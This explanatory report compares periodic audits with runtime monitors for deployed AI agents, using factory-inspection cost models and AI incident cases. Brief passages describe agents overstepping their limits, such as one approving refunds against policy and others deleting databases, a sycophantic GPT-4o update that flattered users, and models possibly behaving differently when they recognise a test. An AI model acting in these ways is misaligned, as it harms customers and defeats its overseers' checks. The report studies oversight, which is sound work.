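# Periodic audits or continuous monitoring of deployed AI: what the economics of factory inspection implies

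## What is being compared: factory inspection, process monitoring, AI audits and runtime monitors

A factory can inspect what it has made and throw out the faulty units, watch its machines and correct them before they make a faulty unit, or ship everything and pay for the complaints. Production economists have worked out which of these is cheapest under given costs and failure rates. A company that deploys an AI system faces a choice that looks similar. It can test the system periodically, monitor it while it runs, do both, or do neither. How much of the factory result carries over to AI depends on how closely the two choices match in structure, and they differ in several respects.

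A company's AI agent might handle a million customer requests a month. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can look up an account, issue a refund or change a booking as well as answer questions. The scale is realistic. Klarna's chief executive, quoted by OODA Loop, said the payments company's agent handled about 1.3 million errands a month roughly a year after launch. *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the US insurer will give agents about a million calls a year, plus payments and claim checks.

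The company can pay for a quarterly audit, a monitor, both, or neither. In the audit, a team grades a few thousand past conversations and runs the agent through a set of test cases. The monitor is a second program that checks every request as it comes through.

### Three strategies in a factory

In *Homogenization and Clustering as a Non-Statistical Methodology to Assess Multi-Parametrical Chain Problems*, Freiesleben and Guérin (2015) compared the factory's options in a single cost model. They treat production as a line of stages, where the output of one stage is the input of the next. The defect rate, d, is the share of units at each stage that are faulty before any checking.

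Inspection means examining the output of a stage and removing faulty units so that nobody does further work on them. In-process monitoring means watching the conditions that cause defects, such as a machine's temperature, and correcting them before they produce a faulty unit. The baseline is zero maintenance, in which the factory checks nothing and ships every unit.

Neither inspection nor monitoring is perfect. The effectiveness of each, e, is the share of defects that it removes or prevents, from 0 to 1. Suppose a single stage makes 1,000 units at a defect rate of 5%, and inspection and monitoring both have an effectiveness of 0.8. With zero maintenance, the factory ships all 1,000 units, of which 50 are bad. Inspection removes 40 bad units, so the factory ships 960, of which 10 are bad. Monitoring prevents 40 bad units, so the factory ships all 1,000, of which 10 are bad. Customers get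 about the same quality from inspection and monitoring, but the factory that inspects has 40 fewer units to sell, even though it paid to make all 1,000.

The 10 bad units that get through are escaped defects, meaning faulty outputs that pass every check and take effect. Freiesleben and Guérin use warranty costs as a stand-in for the damage they do. Some disappointed customers return the product, and each return costs the producer a replacement plus a premium for handling and goodwill. The external failure cost, r, is the expected cost of an escaped defect divided by the variable cost of making one unit. For an AI agent, r could be very large, since a reply costs little to produce and a wrongly approved refund costs its full amount.

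Checking also costs money. There is a fixed cost for having a checking system at all and a variable cost for each unit checked. These quantities give a cost per unit sold for each strategy.

Two simplifications in the model matter a great deal when it is applied to AI. The first is that every unit is inspected, not just a sample. The second is that inspection can err only by missing a defect, so no sound unit is ever scrapped.

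### Audits and monitors for AI

AI systems have no equally tidy vocabulary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with practitioners. It found methods and terminology still "nascent". Its definition of monitoring includes any type of measurement after deployment, "potentially" continuous, so a quarterly test counts. Workshop participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The paper lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing, and the right cadence for monitoring, among its open questions.

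Other researchers use "auditing" and "monitoring" in ways that overlap. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses "auditing" for checks that should run continuously throughout a system's life. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring as continuous observation in production, but its category of manual monitoring includes engineers looking at the system periodically.

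To compare costs, this report defines its terms more narrowly. A periodic audit is an evaluation of a deployed AI system at intervals, using test cases or a sample of past outputs. A runtime monitor is an automated check on the system's inputs, outputs or internal signals while the system runs.

Monitors differ widely in what they do after a check. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes commercial platforms that record an agent's steps, its costs and response times, and a quality grade that another model assigns to its output. Somebody has to read this record and act on it before it can stop anything. Other monitors hold each reply until it has been checked, and block it if it fails. A monitor can also intervene before the agent starts writing a reply. For example, it might detect that the agent has opened the wrong customer's account and pass the request to a person.

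Monitors also raise false alarms, which are sound outputs that a check flags as faulty. Suppose 1% of the million monthly replies, or 10,000, are faulty. A monitor with an effectiveness of 0.8 catches 8,000 of them and misses 2,000. If it also flags 1% of the 990,000 sound replies, it raises 9,900 false alarms, which is more than half of all its flags. The factory model has no term for the staff time these false alarms take up or the customers they annoy.

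The costs also scale differently. The cost of an audit depends on how many cases the auditors grade and how often, and hardly at all on how many requests the agent handles. A monitor uses some computing on every request, and somebody may have to review what it flags. Both have fixed costs, because a company has to connect the monitor to the agent and an audit needs test cases with known right answers. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and found that some needed months of data collection and expert labelling to build a set of such cases.

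### Why the two pairs do not line up

Pairing AI audits with factory inspection and runtime monitors with process monitoring is misleading, even though audits and inspection both look at finished work and the other two are both called monitoring. Three questions are enough to see where the pairing is wrong.

| Regime | Does it examine the output or the system? | Every unit or a sample? | Does it act before or after the defect exists? |
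|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | Output | Every unit | After, by removing the unit |
| Factory in-process monitoring | The process | Every unit | Before |
| Periodic AI audit | The system on test cases, or past outputs | A sample | After, and it removes nothing by itself |
| Runtime monitor that only records | Either | Usually every unit | After, and it removes nothing by itself |
| Runtime monitor that blocks bad answers | Output | Every unit | After, but before the answer takes effect |
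| Runtime monitor that stops or corrects the system | Inputs, internal signals or intermediate steps | Every unit | Before |

Unlike the other methods, the audit catches very few faulty results. The agent handles three million requests in a quarter, and at a defect rate of 1% about 30,000 of the results are faulty. Auditors who grade a random 3,000 conversations will see about 30 of these. The company can apologise to those 30 customers, but the other 29,970 or so faulty results have already taken effect. By the factory's measure, the audit's effectiveness is close to zero. The audit gives the company an estimate of the defect rate, but any benefit comes in later outputs, and only if somebody uses the estimate to repair the agent, restrict it or switch it off.

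A monitor that blocks bad answers does the same job as a factory inspection of every unit. The main difference is that a factory loses the parts it rejects, while an agent can usually try again or pass the customer to a person. Lost units account for much of the expense of factory inspection, so inspection may well look better for AI than Freiesleben and Guérin found it for manufacturing.

A monitor resembles in-process monitoring only if it stops or corrects the system before the system errs, and even then the label depends on what counts as a unit. An agent giving a refund may look up the order, read the policy, choose an amount and send the money. A monitor that catches a wrong amount before the money is sent has inspected the output of one step, but it has also prevented a defect in the whole request. A factory line also has stages, so the model can handle this case if its user decides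 at the start whether d refers to steps or to whole requests.

Companies already mix these regimes. Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who work on deployed agents, and of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on human reviewers and 52% used a language model as a judge. The interviewed teams that used such a judge had it score its confidence in every response, then sent experts the low-confidence responses and a random share of the rest. In the terms above, this combines a runtime monitor on every unit with a small standing audit of what the monitor lets through. The sample is small, leans towards the researchers' contacts and dates from 2025, so it is better evidence that such designs exist than of how common they are.

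At one of the interviewed companies, engineers approve each of the agent's proposed actions before it goes ahead. This is inspection of every unit by hand, which is hardly practical at a million requests a month, since one minute per request would take about a hundred full-time reviewers. The drawback of automatic blocking is delay. Most of the surveyed agents could take minutes to respond, which leaves time for a check. But five of the 20 interviewed teams, including some running voice agents, needed answers in real time, and a monitor on a phone call has to keep up with the conversation.

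### What counts as a defect in an AI system

An AI agent can fail in more ways than a machined part. The part is defective if it misses its specification, and an inspector can usually check that with a gauge.

A deployed AI system can give a wrong answer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* covers the Air Canada case, in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. In factory terms, this was an escaped defect, because the error reached a customer and the airline had to pay for it, as a manufacturer pays a warranty claim.

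A deployed AI system can also produce a harmful output. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data, and a reply that reveals one customer's records to another does harm even if every word is accurate. The system can also take an unauthorised action. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. Amla works for a firm that sells IT services and does not name the company involved, so the case is only an illustration. Complaints are unlikely to reveal this kind of defect, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

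Recognising these failures is often harder than spotting a bad part, partly because the specification may be missing or disputed. Vadlamani and colleagues note that much work on AI safety still proceeds as if people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. They also recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because it wrongly flagged them as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that the tool was fair because its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk in every group. Auditing software has since confirmed both claims. Whether the tool was defective depended on the choice of fairness criterion, which further checking could not have settled.

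Even with an agreed criterion, it may take time to learn whether an output meets it. Code is easy to judge, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Pan and colleagues contrast this with an agent that handles insurance approvals, whose team learns of mistakes through financial losses or delays for patients. Naveed and colleagues likewise found that the true answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so engineers rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the kind of inputs it receives.

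A pass is also weaker evidence of future behaviour for an AI agent than for a factory part. A part that measures correctly today will normally measure correctly tomorrow, but an agent can produce different results from the same request, as Rao and colleagues stress. One success on a test case is therefore only one sample of the agent's possible behaviour.

All this makes effectiveness hard to measure. It is a share of all defects, including those nobody caught. The NIST workshop participants also named the lack of good reference answers as a barrier to measuring performance. A company can count the replies its monitor blocked last month without knowing whether the monitor's effectiveness is 0.9 or 0.3. To find out, somebody has to run an audit by grading a sample of the replies the monitor passed.

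## The production cost model and when each regime is cheaper

If a factory knows its defect rate and how many defects each kind of check catches, it can calculate which inspection strategy is cheapest. Freiesleben and Guérin do this for a production line with n stages. They add up what the factory spends on production, checks and bad units that reach customers, then divide the total by the number of units sold. The cheapest strategy is the one with the lowest cost per unit sold.

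### How inspection and monitoring enter the sum

Dividing cost by units sold instead of units made raises the cost per unit under inspection but not under monitoring. Suppose X units enter the line. A monitor with effectiveness e_m lowers the defect rate at each stage from d to (1 − e_m)d and removes no units, so the factory sells all X. An inspector with effectiveness e_i removes a share e_i d of the units at each stage, leaving X(1 − e_i d) after one stage and X(1 − e_i d)ⁿ after n identical stages.

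With a defect rate of 5% and an effectiveness of 0.8, a single inspection removes 4% of the units, which is tolerable, but fifty in a row leave only 13%. The factory saves a little because later stages do no work on removed units, but it has still paid for part of the work on the 87% it discards. With monitoring at the same rates, the factory sells every unit. In both cases, about 40% of the units sold have at least one fault, because the defects that each check misses accumulate over the 50 stages.

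The factory pays a fixed cost C for production, plus c per unit. Inspection adds a fixed cost I plus i per unit, and monitoring adds a fixed cost M plus m per unit.

In the original model, the external failure cost r reflects warranty returns. If every bad unit comes back and the factory replaces it, r is 1. For r to reach 20, the premium for handling and goodwill would have to be at least 19 times the cost of the unit, so r will usually be around 1 or lower for ordinary goods under warranty.

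Real stages differ, so describing a 50-stage line with inspection takes 301 separate numbers. Freiesleben and Guérin replace these values with averages that keep the final volumes and costs the same. For example, two stages with defect rates of 2% and 8% become two stages at 5.05% each. They can also combine the whole line into one virtual stage, which makes the formulas short enough to read.

| Strategy | Cost per unit sold, one stage |
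|---|---|
| Zero maintenance | C/X + c(1 + rd) |
| Monitoring | (C + M)/X + (c + m)(1 + r(1 − e_m)d) |
| Inspection | [(C + I)/X + (c + i)(1 + rd(1 − e_i)/(1 − e_i d))] / (1 − e_i d) |

With zero maintenance, each unit costs c to make, plus its share of the fixed cost. A fraction d of the units is faulty, and each faulty unit costs a further r times c. Monitoring raises the fixed and variable costs but reduces the faulty fraction.

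The inspection formula does the same, but it divides twice by 1 − e_i d, the share of units that survive inspection. The outer division spreads all the costs over the surviving units. The inner division gives the share of bad units among those sold, which is 10 out of 960, or 1.04%, in the earlier batch of 1,000.

### A worked example

In this example, a part costs $1 to make, the defect rate is 5%, and r is 20, so each bad part that reaches a customer costs about $20. The example omits the fixed cost of production, which is the same under every strategy. Inspection costs $1,000 to set up and 10 cents a part. Monitoring costs $10,000 to set up and 2 cents a part. Both have an effectiveness of 0.8.

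| Parts made | Zero maintenance | Inspection | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2.000 | $2.426 | $11.224 |
| 10,000 | $2.000 | $1.489 | $2.224 |
| 100,000 | $2.000 | $1.395 | $1.324 |
| 1,000,000 | $2.000 | $1.386 | $1.234 |

Without checks, a part costs $2, half of it from failures. Inspection becomes cheaper than no checking at about 1,700 parts, and monitoring does so at about 12,900. Monitoring becomes cheaper than inspection only near 56,000 parts, because its higher set-up cost has to be spread over more parts. At 100,000 parts, monitoring costs about $1.32 per part and inspection about $1.40. At 10,000 parts, monitoring costs $2.22 per part and inspection $1.49.

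Excluding set-up costs, monitoring is 16 cents a part cheaper than inspection. About ten cents of that comes from the lower price of each check, and six from avoiding the loss of parts discarded during inspection. So in a single stage, the price of each check matters more than the loss of saleable output, which is the main theoretical difference between the two strategies.

The ranking is also sensitive to how effective inspection is. If the inspectors caught 87% of the bad parts instead of 80%, inspection would be the cheapest strategy at 100,000 parts.

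The same formulas show how good a monitor has to be before it is worth having at all. Setting the cost of monitoring equal to the cost of zero maintenance gives a critical monitoring effectiveness of

m/(c + m) + (M/X + m)/(r(c + m)d).

At 100,000 parts, the break-even effectiveness is about 0.14, so even a rather poor monitor pays for itself. At 10,000 parts it is 1.02, and because effectiveness cannot exceed 1, even a perfect monitor would lose money.

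### Results for a line of 50 stages

Freiesleben and Guérin run a numerical example on 50 identical stages, mostly with an r of 1. The costs they print imply that each stage spends 10 on making a unit and that each check of either kind costs 1. At a defect rate of 5% per stage and an effectiveness of 0.8, their formulas give a cost per unit sold of about 960 with no checks, 770 with monitoring and 2,600 with inspection.

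Zero maintenance is cheapest when defects are very rare. In this example the threshold is a defect rate of roughly 0.25% per stage, at which about 12% of finished products have a fault. Monitoring adds a tenth to the cost of every unit, while a bad unit costs the factory only one replacement, so monitoring can't save money until more than a tenth of the output is bad.

Zero maintenance is again the cheapest option when defects are very common. At a defect rate of 20% per stage, a monitor that prevents four defects in five still leaves 87% of finished units with a fault, so the factory pays for monitoring and sells mostly bad products. This result is an artefact of assuming that customers buy everything the factory makes. Freiesleben and Guérin acknowledge that they leave out the effect on later sales, and compare the case to a producer who exploits a good reputation for one period. Their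 model also doesn't let the factory stop the line, which a sensible manager would do.

Between those extremes, whether monitoring beats no checking depends mostly on r. When r is 1, monitoring has to prevent at least 35% of defects, even at the most favourable defect rate. That minimum falls to 18% when r is 4. When r is 0.2, monitoring has to prevent more than 80% of defects.

If monitoring and inspection cost the same and r is 1, the critical monitoring effectiveness is never more than 0.48, so a monitor that prevents half of all defects gives a lower production cost than a perfect inspector. Against an inspector with an effectiveness of 0.8, the monitor needs only 0.39, or about 0.12 if r is 0.6. (The paper gives 0.1156, but its own formula yields 0.113.) Below an r of about 0.52, inspection is never the cheapest regime as long as monitoring costs no more than inspection does.

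The figure of 0.52 mostly reflects the work lost when an inspector removes a faulty unit. Some units fail early in the line and some late, so the average discarded unit has received about half of its processing. Fixed costs add slightly to this loss. If shipping a bad unit costs less than about half the cost of making one, the factory is better off shipping it than discarding it.

Freiesleben and Guérin conclude that inspection can beat monitoring only if monitoring is relatively expensive and relatively ineffective, and defects are fairly rare. They recommend that factories already using inspection gradually replace it with monitoring.

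### How real factories differ from the example

These parameters are illustrative. Nobody measured them in a factory, and the numbers from actual production can be very different.

*Inspection planning by defect prediction models and inspection strategy maps* (Verna, Genta and colleagues, 2021) studies the assembly of a device for machines that wrap pallets in plastic film. An Italian company builds about 50 of these devices a year at 29 workstations. The predicted chance of a defect ranges from 0.02% to 8% per station, and the company's inspectors estimate that they miss between 0.1% and 1.2% of defects. All 29 checks together cost about €9 per device, or 0.3% of the €3,000 production cost, compared with 10% in the 50-stage example.

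An escaped defect costs the company between €6 and €1,592 in repairs after the sale. The average, weighted by how often each defect occurs, is about €280, which makes r roughly 0.09. Verna and colleagues estimate that inspection lowers the expected cost of defects and checks from €202 to €10.74 per device, even though under the rule above a factory with such a low r should never inspect.

The two results differ because this company doesn't throw anything away. When an inspector finds a fault, a worker fixes it for at most €2.20. Inspection therefore adds no scrap costs, so it can be worth doing to avoid even modest repair bills. Much of the case against inspection depends on whether faulty units can be repaired. AI agents are closer to the Italian company in this respect because they can usually retry, although a retry costs about as much as the original attempt.

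Verna and colleagues also tried inspecting only the ten stations where an escaped defect costs more than €50. The expected cost fell slightly, to €10.13, a difference well within the margin of error. But the number of escaped defects rose about 80-fold. Most were cheap for the company to fix, so they barely affected the cost. The plan did, however, exceed the company's separate limit on escaped defects.

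Process monitoring also looks less attractive in practice than in the model. *A cost model for the economic evaluation of in-situ monitoring tools*, by Colosimo, Cavalli and Grasso, examines metal 3D printing, where cameras and sensors record each layer as a laser melts it. When they detect a defect, the printer abandons that part and carries on with the others. The saving comes from not finishing a ruined part. The industry calls this monitoring, but in the factory model's terms it is a very early inspection, because it prevents no defects and preserves no output.

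Unlike Freiesleben and Guérin, they include false alarms, which make the printer abandon a good part. These mattered more than missed defects, because a factory pays for false alarms even when it has hardly any defects to find. With a good monitor that raises false alarms on 0.5% of good parts and misses 3% of defects, monitoring paid off once 2% to 6% of parts were scrap, depending on the product. This assumes the printer's price includes the sensors. If the sensors cost an extra €50,000, the threshold rose to between 18% and 21%.

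Colosimo and colleagues checked their model on a build of nine titanium parts, two of which came out warped. The model gave a saving from monitoring of 9.3% per part, and the printing company's own accountants calculated 9.9%. The monitor on that machine usually missed 10% to 20% of defects, so an effectiveness of 0.8 is realistic for this technology. The test is weak, though, because it covers a single build and nobody stopped the printer. Both savings are calculations of what would have happened if someone had.

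### What happens when failures are expensive

The preference for monitoring also depends on r being near 1. This follows from Freiesleben and Guérin's approximation for small defect rates, which becomes very simple if both regimes cost the same.

Consider one defect. A monitor fails to prevent it with probability 1 − e_m, and the failure then costs r. The expected cost is r(1 − e_m). An inspector misses the defect with probability 1 − e_i, which also costs r. But if the inspector finds it, the factory has to discard the unit, at a cost that can be written as s. The expected cost under inspection is r(1 − e_i) + s e_i. Setting the two equal gives the critical monitoring effectiveness:

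e_m = e_i(1 − s/r).

In the 50-stage example, s is about 0.515, equal to the threshold below which inspection is not used. As r grows, s/r approaches zero and the critical effectiveness approaches e_i. The formula gives the following values for an inspector with an effectiveness of 0.8.

| External failure cost r | Monitoring is cheaper if its effectiveness exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
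| 2 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |

When r is 1, a monitor can be half as effective as an inspector and still be cheaper. When r is 1,000, it has to be just as effective, because the value of a discarded unit is trivial next to the damage from an escaped defect. At high stakes, the regime that catches more defects is cheaper, whether it acts before or after a defect occurs.

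Differences in the cost of checking also matter less as failures become more expensive, but their importance shrinks only in proportion to the growth of r times d, the expected loss per unit. Suppose r is 1,000 and monitoring costs more than inspection by a tenth of the cost of a task. If 1% of tasks go wrong, the monitor has to catch about one percentage point more of the defects to justify the extra cost. If only 0.01% go wrong, no improvement in effectiveness could justify it, so a company with a very reliable agent still has reason to care about the price of its checks.

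AI agents can have a very high r, because a task that costs a few cents can do a lot of damage. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An agent that reconciled a financial company's accounting ledger hit a corrupted entry, got stuck in a loop, and made more than 15,000 paid calls to a model in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, or a little over $3 each. If an ordinary correction takes ten calls, the failure cost about 1,500 times as much as the task, not counting the business transactions it disrupted.

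Other cases involve lost data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased months of work on a finished season. The computing for either deletion would have cost no more than a few cents.

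Incidents like these make the news because they are extreme, but r is an average over all escaped defects. Most of an agent's mistakes, such as giving the wrong opening hours, probably cost little. Suppose a reply costs 10 cents to produce, 999 out of 1,000 defects cost the company $1, and the remaining one costs $50,000. The average defect then costs about $51, and r is about 510. If only one defect in 10,000 is the expensive kind, r falls to about 60. A company that has never had such a failure can hardly know which rate is right, so its estimate of r could easily be off by a factor of ten.

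Uneven losses also make effectiveness misleading, because e counts every defect equally. In the example with an r of 510, a check that caught all the $1 mistakes but missed the $50,000 one would have an effectiveness of 0.999 and prevent about 2% of the loss. For an AI agent, the useful figure is the share of expected damage that a check prevents, which can be very different from the share of defects it catches.

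The factory formulas also need a change before anyone uses them for AI. They define the failure cost as a multiple of a unit's variable cost, which includes the cost of checking, so a more expensive check makes each failure more expensive. This is reasonable if the factory replaces the faulty unit and has to check the replacement, but a wrongly approved refund costs the same however much the company spends on checking. In the worked example, holding the failure cost constant at $20 moves the break-even between inspection and monitoring from about 56,000 parts to about 67,000.

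In AI terms, these formulas compare a runtime monitor that blocks finished answers, as inspection would, with one that steps in before the agent makes a mistake. They are little help in evaluating periodic audits, because the benefit of an audit comes in later periods and the factory model covers only one period.

*Warnings of Malfunction*, an older paper in *Management Science*, addresses the choice between audits and monitors more directly. It compares maintenance at fixed intervals with maintenance in response to warning signals, and in each case considers monitoring either the process or its output. Monitoring the process brought significant savings in its numerical examples. This is some support for monitoring from a different kind of model, though again it doesn't come from factory records.

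### Whose losses count

So far r has included only the producer's losses. This is the right number for predicting what a company will do, but it leaves out harm to customers who never claim compensation and to people who never dealt with the company. An agent that reveals one customer's medical details to another may cost its operator nothing if neither complains.

Suppose that in the worked example each bad part still does $20 of damage, but the producer pays only $1 of it, so that r is 1 for the producer. At 100,000 parts, zero maintenance costs the producer $1.05 a part, monitoring $1.13 and inspection $1.17. The producer therefore minimises its own costs by checking nothing, which saves it about $8,000 compared with monitoring. But when everybody's losses are counted, a part costs $2.00 without checks and $1.32 with monitoring, so the decision leaves society as a whole about $68,000 worse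 off.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds the same problem in an economic model of an AI developer that can release a system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group of users first. The developer bears only a small part of the harm the system does to the public, so in some cases it goes straight to full release when a planner who counted all the harm would start with a limited test. The paper also assumes that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, which widens the gap between the developer's choice and the planner's.

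Limited liability makes the problem worse for the largest harms. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a developer has no reason to consider damages above the most it can be made to pay. A company that could pay at most $1 million will treat a $50 million accident as a $1 million one, so r is most likely to be too low where failures are most serious. Their model is about tests before release, but a company deciding how much to spend on checking a deployed agent has the same incentive.

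They argue that fines or taxes after the event cannot fully solve this, partly because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay them. In their model, a regulator does better by requiring a limited trial before deciding on wider release. That result depends on the regulator judging the risks correctly, which is hard given how much experts disagree about them. The simpler point about incentives holds even if the regulator misjudges the risks. A company can use its private r to find its cheapest strategy, but the answer doesn't show how much checking is right for everyone else.

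### The assumptions behind the result

Several assumptions keep the factory model simple, and each is doubtful for deployed AI.

- **Every unit gets checked.** The only choice in the model is whether to check at all. An AI auditor, who sees a sample, also has to decide how large it should be and how often to draw it.

- **The defect rate stays constant.** A factory can work out its best strategy once and keep to it. The defect rate of a deployed agent can change when its users, its tools or the underlying model change, and a strategy that was cheapest in January may be a poor one by June.

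- **Stages are independent.** A fault at one stage doesn't make a fault at the next any more likely, and each check can find only the defects of its own stage. For an AI agent, a misread account number at the first step can spoil every step after it. On the other hand, somebody who checks the final answer may notice a mistake from much earlier, which the factory model rules out. This restriction makes inspection look worse on a long line than it needs to.

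- **Effectiveness is known.** *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, a study of production lines with imperfect inspectors, gives some reassurance here. It found that the average error rate could strongly affect where a factory should inspect and what a good unit costs, while random variation in inspectors' performance made little difference. So a company can probably live with a monitor that has good and bad days. It is in more trouble if it believes that the monitor catches 80% of defects and the true figure is 30%.

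- **Nothing reacts to being checked.** A steel part has the same diameter whether or not anyone measures it. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In either case the audit would measure a defect rate that doesn't apply the rest of the time.

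## Why the failure rate of a deployed AI system changes

A company that assumes a constant defect rate can lose money when the rate changes. In the worked example, at 100,000 parts and an r of 20, monitoring pays for itself once more than about 0.75% of parts are faulty. A factory with a rate of 0.5% therefore saves 4 cents a part by checking nothing. If the rate rises to 5% unnoticed, checking nothing costs it 68 cents a part. Monitoring every batch would pay for itself if more than about one batch in 18 had the 5% rate and the rest stayed at 0.5%.

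For an AI agent, it matters how often periods with a high defect rate occur and how long they last. Drift, a change in a deployed system's defect rate over time, can result from updates by the company or its model supplier, or from changes in the customers or in the tools and data the agent uses.

### The deployer's own updates

Companies keep editing their agents' instructions, settings and software. These changes are the easiest to test because the company knows when it is making them, but large developers with extensive tests have still released bad ones.

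On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern, and it released the update on the basis of the test and trial results. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Engineers changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

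The user trial was a poor check on this fault. It measured, among other things, how often people gave answers a thumbs-up, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the model's training. A model that had learned to please people would therefore tend to do well in the trial.

In a later case, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worse. Engineers first lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning to make it respond faster. Their tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which they thought was worth the faster responses, but users disagreed. The second change contained a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour, and users found the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated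 tests and the company's own staff, partly because two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce.

The third change was an instruction to keep messages short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm. After complaints, engineers removed the agent's instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

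### Changes behind a fixed name

An agent can also change when its owner has done nothing, because most companies use a language model run by a provider. They name the model they want in each request, but the provider controls the servers, filters and default settings behind that name.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how well an audit's results hold up under these conditions. In the audit, an imaginary investment fund asks a model whether to back a start-up and how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied over 216 combinations, each repeated 25 times. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. In September and October 2026, Facchini tested the one still available, the successors to the other three, and a model from a fifth provider. The audits used 248,400 requests in total.

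After a year, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third had disappeared from the service that Facchini used to reach it. The fourth, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with its release date in the name, was still available, but its preferences had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026, and its preference for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero.

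A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall shift. The individual changes are less certain, because none was significant under the strictest statistical test. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change, but the result for one of Anthropic's models had risen from 0.71 to 0.88, though the model's name had not changed. With only one repeat per model, it is hard to tell how much of that rise is ordinary variation.

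The direction of the main bias was much more stable than its size. All 16 runs on the original pitch, including those on successor models, favoured elite founders. An audit that finds a bias of this kind may therefore remain roughly right after the model is replaced, but a company that wants to calculate costs needs to know the size. It also needs to keep measuring the right thing. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave elite ones about €30,400 more than the rest, and its successor gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who looked only at these amounts would have reported an improvement, even though the gap in how often the two groups were funded grew from 7 percentage points with the older model to 33 with its successor.

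Companies get little warning of such changes. Providers say they give anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a standard model, and none of the contracts that Facchini examined guarantees a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each had a policy of six months' notice but gave three in the cases studied. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the model's replies showed it. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

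Sometimes the provider doesn't know about the change either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes server bugs from August and September 2025. The first, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more bugs in late August interfered with how models selected words, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

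Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A customer's own audit would probably have done no better. If a company had graded 3,000 requests in mid-August, about 24 would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to stand out if most of those 24 still received passable answers. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

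### Different customers and different requests

The defect rate can rise even if the agent stays the same. Take an agent that gets 0.5% of order enquiries wrong and 5% of refund disputes. If disputes make up a tenth of its work, its defect rate is 0.95%. If they grow to three-tenths, perhaps after a bad batch of products, the rate rises to 1.85%.

The operator first sees a change in what people ask about. A fresh random sample of conversations will show the increase in failures, but a fixed set of test cases won't, because the agent still answers each of those cases as well as it did before.

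New uses can also make each defect more harmful. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier. Flattery can do much more harm to someone in a mental health crisis than to someone who wants help with a slogan. The external failure cost, r, can therefore change over time, as the defect rate can.

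### Changes in tools and data

An agent also depends on price lists, policy documents and other companies' software. When one of these changes, the agent typically starts to fail at one kind of task but performs its other tasks as well as before.

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Its official registry lists servers that offer these tools, each with a description of at most 100 characters. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry, covering 19,099 servers over 89 days from April to July 2026.

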